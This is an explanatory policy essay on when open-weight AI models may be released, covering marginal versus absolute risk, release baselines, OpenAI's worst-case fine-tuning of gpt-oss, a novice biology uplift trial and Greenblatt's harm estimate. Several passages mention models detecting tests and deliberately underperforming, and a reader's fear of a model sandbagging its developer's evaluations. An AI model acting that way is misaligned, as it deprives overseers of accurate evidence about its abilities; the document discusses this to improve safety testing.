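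One test used a model with 800 million weights and a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting the modules worked nearly as well as filtering the subjects out of the training data, and it withstood harmful retraining about as well. Under the same retraining, a model that had undergone unlearning recovered nearly all of its lost ability. One training run also produced 16 possible versions, since a developer can keep or delete each module.

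Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion weights. Deletion set larger models back further relative to unaltered models of the same size, but in absolute terms they still knew more about the deleted subjects than smaller models did. A capability threshold concerns absolute ability, so a large model could lose much of its knowledge of virology and remain above the limit. The experiments also measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help anyone with a real task. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the company has not used the method in any Claude model, and that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

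#### How much credit should a developer take?

A safeguard that survives publication makes the model less dangerous, but it doesn't justify a higher limit. If filtering halves a model's uplift, and testers confirm this after trying to undo the filtering by retraining the model, the developer should compare the lower figure with the ordinary limit for open weights. Raising the limit as well would count the same protection twice. If nobody has tried to undo the safeguard, the developer should assume it offers little protection.

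Most developers' tests would not yet support such a comparison. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's criteria for evaluating open weights, and most met none.

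## Should risk be judged in full or only against what is already available?

How much uplift a model gives depends on which tools people already have. A new release may provide a lot of uplift to people who have only a search engine but almost none to people who already have last year's open models.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes absolute risk, the total amount of risk, from marginal risk, the difference from some baseline. Suppose a certain kind of cyberattack succeeds 100 times a year, and publishing a new model would raise that to 105. The absolute risk is 105 successful attacks a year, and the marginal risk is five. A developer could ask whether the world can tolerate 105 attacks a year, or whether five more are acceptable.

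Developers have good reason to focus on the five attacks that release would add, because withholding the model can't prevent the other 100. If withholding it prevented none, the developer would give up the benefits of release for nothing. Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so nobody has much data on their total probability, but testers can give two groups the same task with different tools and compare the results. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar comparison to organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI, because they often can't find out what the correct results would have been.

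### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for judging how much open models add to a particular danger. One of its examples is the automated search for vulnerabilities, software flaws that an attacker can use to break in.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, individual hackers, small groups or states use a model to look for flaws.
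2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, and they need only one flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first and repair what they find, companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and layers of protection can keep one flaw from exposing a whole system.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated this work with an open model. They also doubted that hosted services could reliably spot the misuse.
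5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Language models had already extended the reach of a popular testing tool and helped analysts understand malicious software.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly shift the balance towards attackers.

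Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in this case. They reached the opposite conclusion for sexual images of people who had not consented to them, because open image models could learn to depict a particular person, many ran on a phone or laptop, and people had already used them to cause serious harm. When the team applied the same method to seven earlier studies of misuse, it found six of them incomplete.

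The conclusion about cyberattacks is now out of date. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) judges that Chinese AI systems, which their developers mostly release with open weights, can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. This illustrates a difficulty with the fourth step, because evidence of real misuse usually arrives after a release, so a developer also has to forecast. Kapoor and colleagues say that their method is not a complete guide to release decisions, since it does not weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen threats.

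### The choice of baseline

Whether to withhold a model's weights can depend on the baseline used to judge its risk. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, a person attempting an attack succeeds 6% of the time with a new open model.

| Baseline | Success rate without the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 2% | 4 points |
| Best existing open model | 5% | 1 point |
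| Best hosted model, safeguards switched off | 12% | −6 points |
| The same hosted model as customers get it | 2.5% | 3.5 points |

The last row assumes that the hosted model's safeguards stop 95% of attempts and that the people they stop go back to web search.

The −6 is misleading, because attackers cannot switch off the safeguards of a hosted model. To measure the effect of its own decision, a developer should compare its model with whatever attackers could actually get if it withheld the weights. Here that is the best existing open model, so releasing the weights would add one point, or ten extra successes in 1,000 attempts. The four points are the total that open models have added, which also matters because three of those points came from earlier releases, whose developers may also have considered only what each one added.

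OpenAI compared gpt-oss with both closed and open models before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even the versions OpenAI had retrained for harm performed worse in biology and cybersecurity than o3, one of its closed models. Compared with open models, gpt-oss might have increased biological capabilities slightly. Both findings contributed to the decision to release it. The comparison with o3 tested gpt-oss against a fixed limit, because OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" capability level. It did not show that attackers already had equivalent help, because o3's weights weren't public. The comparison with open models came closer to measuring marginal risk.

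*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also limits marginal thresholds mainly to dangers that existed before AI. For loss of control, there is no earlier rate of AI systems escaping control to subtract.

### How small increases add up

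Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 attacks succeed each year and that ten open models come out one after another. Each adds 5% to the risk left by the one before. The first raises the number of attacks to 105 and the second to about 110, and after n releases it is:

100 × 1.05ⁿ

If a rule allows each new release to raise total risk by 5%, and each one does, total risk will be about 63% higher after ten releases, even though every developer obeyed the rule. After fifteen releases, it will be more than double the original level.

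Williams and colleagues call this gradual version the "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a sudden version, in which one developer with weak protections prompts many others to loosen theirs at once. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let risk grow exponentially. It particularly criticizes developers that compare each open-weight release with their last one, because they cannot withdraw the earlier model if the total risk turns out too high.

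A rule that permitted no increase in risk would stop the drift in this example. European transport regulation has such a rule, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. But a new open model adds to the models people have already downloaded, whereas a new train often replaces an old one. Williams and colleagues point out that an attacker might combine two models with different strengths, and that accidents such as bad health advice become more common as more people use a model.

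Testing errors can also push the baseline upward. If testers underestimate how dangerous a model is, it passes and becomes the baseline for the next one. Overestimates don't offset this, because the developer withholds the model and the baseline stays where it was.

Marginal risk also depends on the order of release. If two developers finish equally dangerous models in the same month, the first to publish adds almost all the risk and the second adds almost none. If each expects the other to publish, each can claim that its own release makes no difference. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies could behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to.

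A forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, compares marginal-risk reasoning about AI to the same reasoning about an insecure laboratory that might start a pandemic. The comparison is apt, though biosecurity researchers sometimes judge risk this way. Williams and colleagues note that one more laboratory working with a virus that several others already handle may add fairly little risk. But those laboratories are regulated much more strictly than AI developers.

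### Limits that follow the leaders

A developer can turn marginal risk into a simple rule by ranking its model against the strongest ones available. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek's policy uses such rankings, with stricter conditions for models that match the open or overall leaders in a risk area. Tse and colleagues similarly want the most intensive testing and an outside audit for an open model that surpasses the closed frontier, and lighter checks for one well below it. Comparisons with rivals are also common among closed developers. Williams and colleagues found them, explicitly or implicitly, in at least six of the 13 safety frameworks that companies had published by October 2025.

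Ranking a new model against those already available is relatively easy, because a developer can run the same tests on every model without estimating how many attacks or deaths would follow. Williams and colleagues object that companies often cannot assess a competitor's abilities or safeguards. This is less of a problem when the competitor's weights are public, because testers can download the model, remove its refusals and examine it under the same conditions as their own. Ranking also avoids blocking a release that would only give people what they can already get.

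The drawback of judging risk only against what is already available is that the permitted level rises whenever the leading models improve. Suppose models are scored for dangerous ability, and the best open model has 40 and the best closed model has 60. A new open model with a score of 50 would face extra conditions. If a rival then released an open model with a score of 55, the 50-point model would qualify for routine release, even though it was no safer than before.

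The change could be abrupt. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) recounts how Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard within a day of its launch. That leaderboard measured skill at building the visible parts of websites, which poses little danger. But if a similar jump occurred in a dangerous area, the limit would loosen as soon as the weights were public for everyone who compared models with the best open one.

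Closed models are a worse reference point than open ones. If the best closed model's score rose from 60 to 80, an open model scoring 70 would no longer exceed the frontier. Yet attackers might gain little from the closed model's improvement, because they could use it only through a service with safeguards. Publishing the 70-point model would then give them nearly as much new help as before. A rule based on rankings can also be too strict, since the most capable model may still be harmless.

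Remler argues that basing national security policy on the gap between American and Chinese AI systems encourages complacency when the gap grows and defeatism when it narrows. A system that can run a cyber campaign on its own is a threat whether or not a better one exists.

### Limits that stay fixed

Other industries often use fixed limits, which do not loosen because a competitor is less safe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites an American aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

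AI developers cannot yet estimate risk with anything like this precision, so most of them set fixed limits on capability instead. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose categories based on expected harm, with the response to each decided in advance. Deciding in advance makes it harder for a company to change its standard once it has a finished model it wants to release.

A fixed limit may block the release of a model whose capabilities are already available. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed a range of models against fixed warning lines and could not rule out that most of them were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. This does not show that the models were dangerous, but a developer that withheld every model it could not clear might hold back one no more dangerous than those already in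 use, and so prevent very little harm.

### Can the two approaches be combined?

One proposed fix is to record the cumulative contribution as well as the marginal one, as DeepSeek plans to do. Tse and colleagues also want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has shifted the appropriate threshold. A record alone would not stop the drift in the earlier example, because all ten models would still pass the 5% rule. Developers also need a limit on total risk at which releases stop. If they agreed to let risk rise no more than 25% above its starting point, the first four models would pass, bringing the number of attacks to about 122, but the fifth would fail because it would raise the number to about 128.

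The developer of the fifth model might reasonably complain, since its model adds the same percentage as each of the four that passed. The total increase also depends on every developer's releases, so a company that records only its own will miss most of it.

Another solution is to fix the baseline at a particular date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline that includes only the technology of, say, 2023 with one that includes the most dangerous models now available. It recommends that developers state which kind they use. Against a fixed baseline, the tenth model in the example would count as part of a 63% increase rather than as a 5% increase.

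But marginal risk measured from a fixed baseline is absolute risk minus a constant. A limit on one is therefore a limit on the other, and a fixed baseline brings back the problem of forbidding what people can already get. The baseline also becomes harder to estimate as it gets older. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses as its baseline how phishing, ransomware and other attacks would go without significant use of AI. Recent incidents will become less useful for estimating that baseline as more attackers and defenders adopt AI.

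An absolute ceiling keeps the marginal rule and adds a limit on total risk. With a ceiling of 130 attacks a year, developers in the example could publish five models but not the sixth. A ceiling also allows for the possibility that risk may already be intolerable at the starting point, which a cumulative allowance ignores. The difficulty is deciding where to set the ceiling. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes DeepSeek as saying that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. A ceiling based on judgement is still useful if the developer sets it before having a model to release, but the ceiling should leave room for error.

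A capability ceiling for releasing weights is hardest to defend once another developer has exceeded it. A developer that then ignores its own ceiling is letting its limit rise with whatever others release. Keeping to the ceiling, however, may sacrifice the benefits of release while preventing almost no harm. A narrow exception would be reasonable when tests with both models' safeguards removed show that an existing open model already gives the same attackers equal help at a similar cost. Similar scores on a general leaderboard would not be enough, nor would a closed model with the same abilities.

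## How can anyone test whether a model is past the limit?

A developer can apply a limit only if it can tell how dangerous a model is before publishing the weights. Nobody can measure that directly, because any harm would come later and mostly from strangers. Developers and governments therefore use proxies, and those that are easiest to measure are the least closely related to danger.

| Proxy | What it measures | Cost | How it fails |
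|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic used to train the model | Very low, and available before training | Misses better methods and later changes |
| General capability scores | Skill in ordinary subjects | Low | An average hides one dangerous strength |
| Distance behind the frontier | Gap between the model and the leader | Low | The gap varies by skill, and the leader may be harmless or already dangerous |
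| Dangerous-capability tests | Performance on tasks that resemble parts of an attack | Moderate to high | Results depend on the testers' effort and the realism of the tasks |
| Uplift trials | How much the model helps people do a task | High, and takes months | Few participants, and models that are old by publication |

### The cheap proxies

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common approximation is six FLOP for each weight and each token of training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives:

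6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That puts it between the two best-known lines, 10²⁵ FLOP, which appears in European Union law, and 10²⁶, which appears in Californian law.

Compute is the only one of these proxies that a developer can calculate before the model exists. Compute thresholds are common in policy, but Newman and colleagues note that they have significant limitations. Better training methods achieve the same ability with less compute. If they halved the requirement every year, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, which is below both thresholds. A model's performance also depends on how people run it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model scored 50.4% on a mathematics competition at its lowest reasoning setting and 92.5% at its highest, with the same weights and therefore the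 same training compute.

General capability scores, which come from tests of subjects such as science and programming, can predict dangerous knowledge fairly well. OpenAI found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general scores, even though o4-mini had trained on about twice as much biology data. But an average can hide an unusual strength. According to CBS News, Moonshot AI claims that Kimi K3 trails the best American models overall but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

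Distance behind the frontier has the same weakness. Estimates of the overall lag also differ. The Singapore Consensus puts it at several months, and *Open Technical Problems* puts it at six to 12 months. These figures are more useful as forecasts. If a closed developer discovers a dangerous ability in its newest model, open developers should expect to face the same problem within about a year, but they still have to test each model for that ability.

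### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Developers of open models used to report how often the finished model refused harmful requests. OpenAI thought this tested the wrong version, because a determined attacker would alter the model first. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity, then tested the altered versions. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning, or more generally, worst-case fine-tuning. It did not release the altered versions and described the method only in outline.

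OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for the answers the trainer wants. OpenAI first rewarded compliance with harmful requests, and refusals fell to nearly zero without much loss of general ability. It then trained one version on biology problems with access to a web browser, and another on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text.

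OpenAI wanted to know whether either version reached the "High" level in its safety policy. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, to create a known biological threat. The main biology tests were stand-ins for parts of that work.

| Test | Expert score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | About 20% | The released model scored 0% because it refused, and the fine-tuned one beat the experts |
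| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge that specialists pick up in practice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | All models scored between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | All models scored below the median expert |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | All models scored below this |

Fine-tuned gpt-oss was good at answering biology questions but poor at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI also pointed out that the model could not process images, which limits its use in a laboratory.

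OpenAI compared gpt-oss on biology with o3, which was already below High. It used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking o3 or splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice test and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind OpenAI's closed model on the multiple-choice test. OpenAI's paper and model card used slightly different versions of gpt-oss, and a difference this small should not decide a release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, and the fine-tuned versions did about as well as o3 on average.

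OpenAI compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with three other open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did best in biology, scoring three to five points above DeepSeek's model on SecureBio's tests. But OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. On most tests, at least one of the other models already matched or nearly matched the released version of gpt-oss. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and their scores strengthened the case for release.

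Fine-tuning helped less in cybersecurity. OpenAI trained the model on 264 challenges and tested it on professional-level challenges kept out of training. It scored three points below o3. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws, but would attract attention on a live network. The models also tried to take over five small simulated networks, and none succeeded without hints.

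The model failed mostly because it misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches, which have little to do with hacking. That is reassuring about gpt-oss but less so about later models, because developers are trying to fix these problems for ordinary users.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area, even after fine-tuning. The company thought the marginal risk was small but warned that its results were noisy. It expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

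### Outside criticism and later tests

SecureBio, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed a draft of the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. In response, OpenAI added training data and the test with unpublished procedures, and explained its expert scores more clearly.

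OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. The first was to let the model make several attempts at every test and choose the best, which OpenAI thought would add little. The second was to stop using the published procedures to set thresholds, because they covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept them because dropping them would have left a large gap. The third was to recalculate the closed models' scores to account for refusals. OpenAI declined because those models rarely refused its mostly harmless questions.

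The review was also narrow. METR (2025) says OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or the merits of releasing the weights, so its involvement is not an endorsement of the release.

OpenAI listed several reasons it might have underestimated the model's capabilities. Its training sets were small, its software tools were simple, and it had not put back the biology documents it had filtered out before training. Someone with better data or tools might have made the model more capable.

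*Open Technical Problems*, published in a journal in March 2026, still named OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Thinking Machines ran similar but narrower tests on its Inkling models that July. The company describes removing the models' refusals, but not the additional training in dangerous skills that OpenAI attempted, so its results are less informative about what a well-funded attacker could add. It also brought in four outside organisations, including FAR.AI for weapons and cyberattacks and Apollo Research for sabotage and other signs of losing control. The conclusions are hard to check because the company's public account gives no scores.

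Tse and colleagues now recommend worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary step for open releases. They also want testers to try other ways of altering a model, such as merging it with another, and want auditors to have full access to the weights. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that no accepted way to estimate the worst case rigorously exists yet.

### The 2026 laboratory trial

A model that answers biology questions well may still be of little use to someone working in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and work on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers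 told them what to achieve but not how.

In one trial, researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, so the trial is more relevant to open weights than a test of an ordinary chatbot would be.

The primary endpoint, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the most important result, was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but even this fell just short of statistical significance.

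Hong and colleagues then combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit, though the estimated probability that AI helped at least somewhat was 85.5%. People with AI also tended to get further, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

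The trial does not show that the models were safe. So few people completed the core tasks that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the group without AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also had only four hours of training in using AI, and nobody had fine-tuned the models for the work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

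It does not prove danger either, because the estimated benefit is uncertain and the tasks left out much of what an attacker would have to do, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps into one process. AI could also help with this untested work in ways the tasks would not show.

The models date from mid-2025. Participants began with o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and others of that generation, and got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks. The trial therefore can't show how much a model released in late 2026 would help a novice.

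### How a dangerous model can pass

A dangerous model can pass a test because the testers did not draw out its full abilities, a problem known as weak elicitation. The gpt-oss score of 0% on the long biology questions is an extreme case, since the same model beat the experts once OpenAI had trained it to answer. Testers may also make mistakes that are harder to notice, such as choosing poor training examples or giving the model too little time or the wrong tools. *Open Technical Problems* notes that the choice of examples has a large effect on the result. A failed attempt to make a model dangerous therefore shows only that one team could not do it with its data and budget.

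Testers can also stop too soon. OpenAI ran 30 trials on each imitation network. A model with a 9.5% chance of success on each try will fail all 30 about 5% of the time. An attacker who made 12 independent attempts with that model would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

Some tests are too easy to distinguish between strong models. OpenAI stopped reporting high-school hacking challenges for this reason. If an old model and a new one both score 98%, the new one seems to add no risk, even if it can do much harder things. Tests that are too hard have the same problem. All the models scored zero on the simulated networks when they had no help, so those scores could not show which model was closest to succeeding.

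Frontier models are also getting better at detecting when they are being tested, according to Tse and colleagues, and some exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves differently in a test could appear weaker or safer than it is. This is another reason to fine-tune a model before testing, because rewarding it for success on dangerous tasks should make deliberate underperformance harder to sustain. Testers can also vary the tasks and read records of the model's work for signs that it detected the test.

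Finally, a model may become dangerous after it passes its tests. Newman and colleagues cite a study in which a team of AI agents (models that use software tools on their own) did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a test involving software vulnerabilities. Someone could build such a team around an open model months after its release.

### How a harmless model can fail

A high score can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. OpenAI reports that o3 beat 80% of the experts on the multiple-choice biology test. But novices in the laboratory trial who could use o3 and several other strong models completed the core tasks no more often than people without AI.

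Hong and colleagues suggest some reasons. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. When participants tried to assemble pieces of DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences. Laboratory work also depends on practical skills that are easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. An expert might have got much more from the same models, so the gap between test scores and real help depends on the user.

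Hacking tests can mislead in a similar way. A capture-the-flag challenge always has a solution, while a real network may have no flaw within the attacker's reach and may have people watching for intruders. OpenAI says even its simulated networks were simpler than real corporate systems. It treated poor results as strong evidence that a model lacked important skills, but did not treat good results as proof that it had reached High.

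Better tests would prevent some of these false alarms, whereas a lower threshold would catch more dangerous models only by adding to them.

### What a usable release test would include

Developers can use compute and general scores to decide which models need closer testing, as long as they also run a few quick tests in each dangerous area to catch unusual strengths. Spending a million dollars attacking every small open model would be wasteful, but a low compute figure alone should not exempt a model whose scores are close to the leaders'.

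If a model needs closer testing, testers should examine what an outsider could download, which is the weights without the filters and account checks on the developer's servers. They should then remove the model's refusals, train it further in the dangerous area and give it good software tools. They should also report how much they spent, because a $10,000 attempt cannot rule out what a $1 million attempt might achieve.

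Tests should include long practical tasks as well as questions, and should be hard enough that current models pass some and fail others. Scores from human experts help interpret the results. For marginal risk, testers should give the leading open models the same fine-tuning and tools as the model being tested. For absolute risk, the developer should decide before testing which result would stop the release, leaving a margin for what the testers miss and for later gains.

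Outside testers need access to the weights, enough time to try their own methods and permission to publish what they find. Fourteen business days may be enough to improve a developer's tests, but that is too short for a trial like that of Hong and colleagues, in which the laboratory work alone took eight weeks.

Such trials are too slow and expensive to run before every release. Developers could instead share the cost of running one regularly, using the strongest open model with its refusals removed and enough participants to detect a moderate effect. The results would help them interpret the cheaper tests. If novices gained little from a model that outscored experts on a written test, a similar score should count for less in the next decision. If they gained a lot, even a somewhat weaker model might be too dangerous to publish.

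## What should happen when the evidence is uncertain?

Even good tests often leave a developer unsure, so a release rule needs a default for models that nobody can show to be either safe or dangerous.

The default can be to publish the weights unless someone shows that the release would add serious harm, or to withhold them unless someone shows that the model is safe. DeepSeek's policy adopts the second default.

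### How the defaults differ

Suppose that 100 models come up for release and ten of them are dangerous. The developers test all of them, with these invented results:

| Test result | Safe models | Dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence of safety | 50 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 38 | 6 |
| Good evidence of serious harm | 2 | 3 |

If the default is to publish, 95 models come out, and the seven dangerous ones among them account for most of the errors. If the default is to withhold, only one dangerous model comes out, but 40 safe ones stay unpublished.

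Whether to publish or withhold depends on how bad the errors are. If publishing a safe model does 10 units of good and publishing a dangerous one does 50 units of harm, as in the earlier example, publishing the whole inconclusive group does 380 units of good and 300 of harm. Publishing is then the better default, unless waiting would produce better evidence. Withholding becomes better once a dangerous model does more than about 63 units of harm.

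The default also affects how much evidence is produced. When the default is to publish, whoever objects has to produce evidence of danger. This is usually a government or an outside researcher, who often cannot examine the weights until everyone else can. The developer has little reason to look hard for danger, because it can publish even if its tests are inconclusive. When the default is to withhold, the developer has to produce the evidence, and it cannot publish if its tests are inconclusive. That gives it a reason to test, but also a reason to choose easy tests, so somebody independent has to check them.

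Neither default works without a stated standard of proof. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, so demanding complete proof amounts to a ban. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a former White House staffer complained of a similar problem with hosted models. The Trump administration had in effect begun to decide which frontier models could be generally released, but nobody, including its own officials, knew what a developer had to show. The staffer argued that the government would refuse every request until there was a standard.

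A default of publishing can fail in the opposite way if no finding could stop a release. The newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* argues that no law can deal with catastrophic risks if it also lets anyone post any open model, whatever the government decides.

### An estimate of the harm from release

Both defaults treat proof of serious harm as a reason to withhold a model. Ryan Greenblatt challenges even this, arguing for tolerating some harmful releases. His calculation in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* concerns models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. When he wrote, Anthropic had recently said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had this capability. Greenblatt compares a world with open models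 at that level to one without them, in which good safeguards stop closed models from helping with biological weapons.

1. **Deaths.** He puts the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thinks the open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. His overall estimate is about 100,000 expected deaths a year.
2. **Damages.** He values each life at $1 million to $10 million, a range that allows for the wider economic damage of a pandemic. That makes the expected damage $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.
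3. **Ordinary benefits.** To match this, open weights would have to raise economic output by around 0.1% to 1% above what the same models would add if their developers kept the weights. He doubts that they would, so at this point release looks harmful.
4. **Larger risks.** He puts the chance that AI systems will take control from humans at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from AI takeover and other sources at perhaps 20% of humanity. He thinks open models would reduce these dangers, through outside safety research and greater public awareness, by enough to outweigh the deaths in the first step.

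Greenblatt does not estimate that reduction, but the size needed can be calculated from his other figures. Twenty percent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths, so a year of open release would offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced that risk by one part in 16,000. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Assumption | Share of the larger risk that a year of open release must remove |
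|---|---|
| Greenblatt's figures | 1 in 16,000 |
| 30,000 deaths a year from release | 1 in 53,000 |
| 1 million deaths a year from release | 1 in 1,600 |
| Larger risks kill 1% of humanity in expectation | 1 in 800 |
| Larger risks kill 0.01% of humanity in expectation | 1 in 8 |

The dollar value of a life matters only in the third step. It doesn't affect this comparison, because deaths appear on both sides. The estimate of deaths from release matters more, but even increasing it tenfold leaves the required reduction tiny. The result depends much more on the size of the larger risks, so someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely should reject the conclusion.

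It depends most on whether open models reduce or increase those risks. Greenblatt acknowledges that open models could also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. If a year of open release increased the larger risks by one part in 16,000, the expected death toll would double. No study could detect an effect that small in either direction, so the calculation is a weak basis for overriding strong evidence that a particular model is dangerous.

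#### Objections to the estimate

The figures in the first step account for only part of the estimated 100,000 deaths a year. An extra 0.1% annual chance of 30 million deaths adds 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires a chance of about 0.33%, deadlier pandemics, or many deaths in smaller attacks. Greenblatt says the estimate is very uncertain and depends heavily on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are. He also worries that publicity after an early attack could inspire others.

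One reader thought 0.1% was too low. Another pointed out that terrorists already have many cheap ways to do great damage and rarely seem to use them. Greenblatt agreed that potential bioterrorists are few, but thought a small number of slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify such low probabilities.

Other replies concerned the larger risks. One reader suggested that a wave of biological attacks might impair society's decisions at a critical time, and that open weights would give near-frontier abilities to states such as North Korea that probably can't build such models themselves. Another feared that a powerful model would deliberately do badly on its developer's tests, and that the developer would then release its weights and lose any chance of containing it. Somebody also responded to the objection that safety researchers barely used DeepSeek's largest models, saying that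 they do use models with 70 billion parameters, which can come fairly close to the frontier.

#### What Greenblatt would accept

Greenblatt tolerates these releases more than he supports them. He describes them as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He thinks a company that published such a model would be acting unilaterally and aggressively, unless an impartial, legitimate outside body had made the decision. But he advises people whose main worry is AI takeover not to campaign against the releases, partly because open models are popular and fighting their supporters would do political damage.

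He still wants developers to test seriously for the danger and keep any promises they have made. Before publishing a model at this level, they should at least filter virology out of its training data, which he guesses might reduce the risk by a factor of two or three. That would lower his estimate to between 33,000 and 50,000 deaths a year. They should also publicly support better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which he thinks could remove most of the risk until models can help with advanced weapons research.

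He tolerates open weights for now, but thinks they will probably be bad once models can substantially speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help.

### Tiers between publishing and withholding

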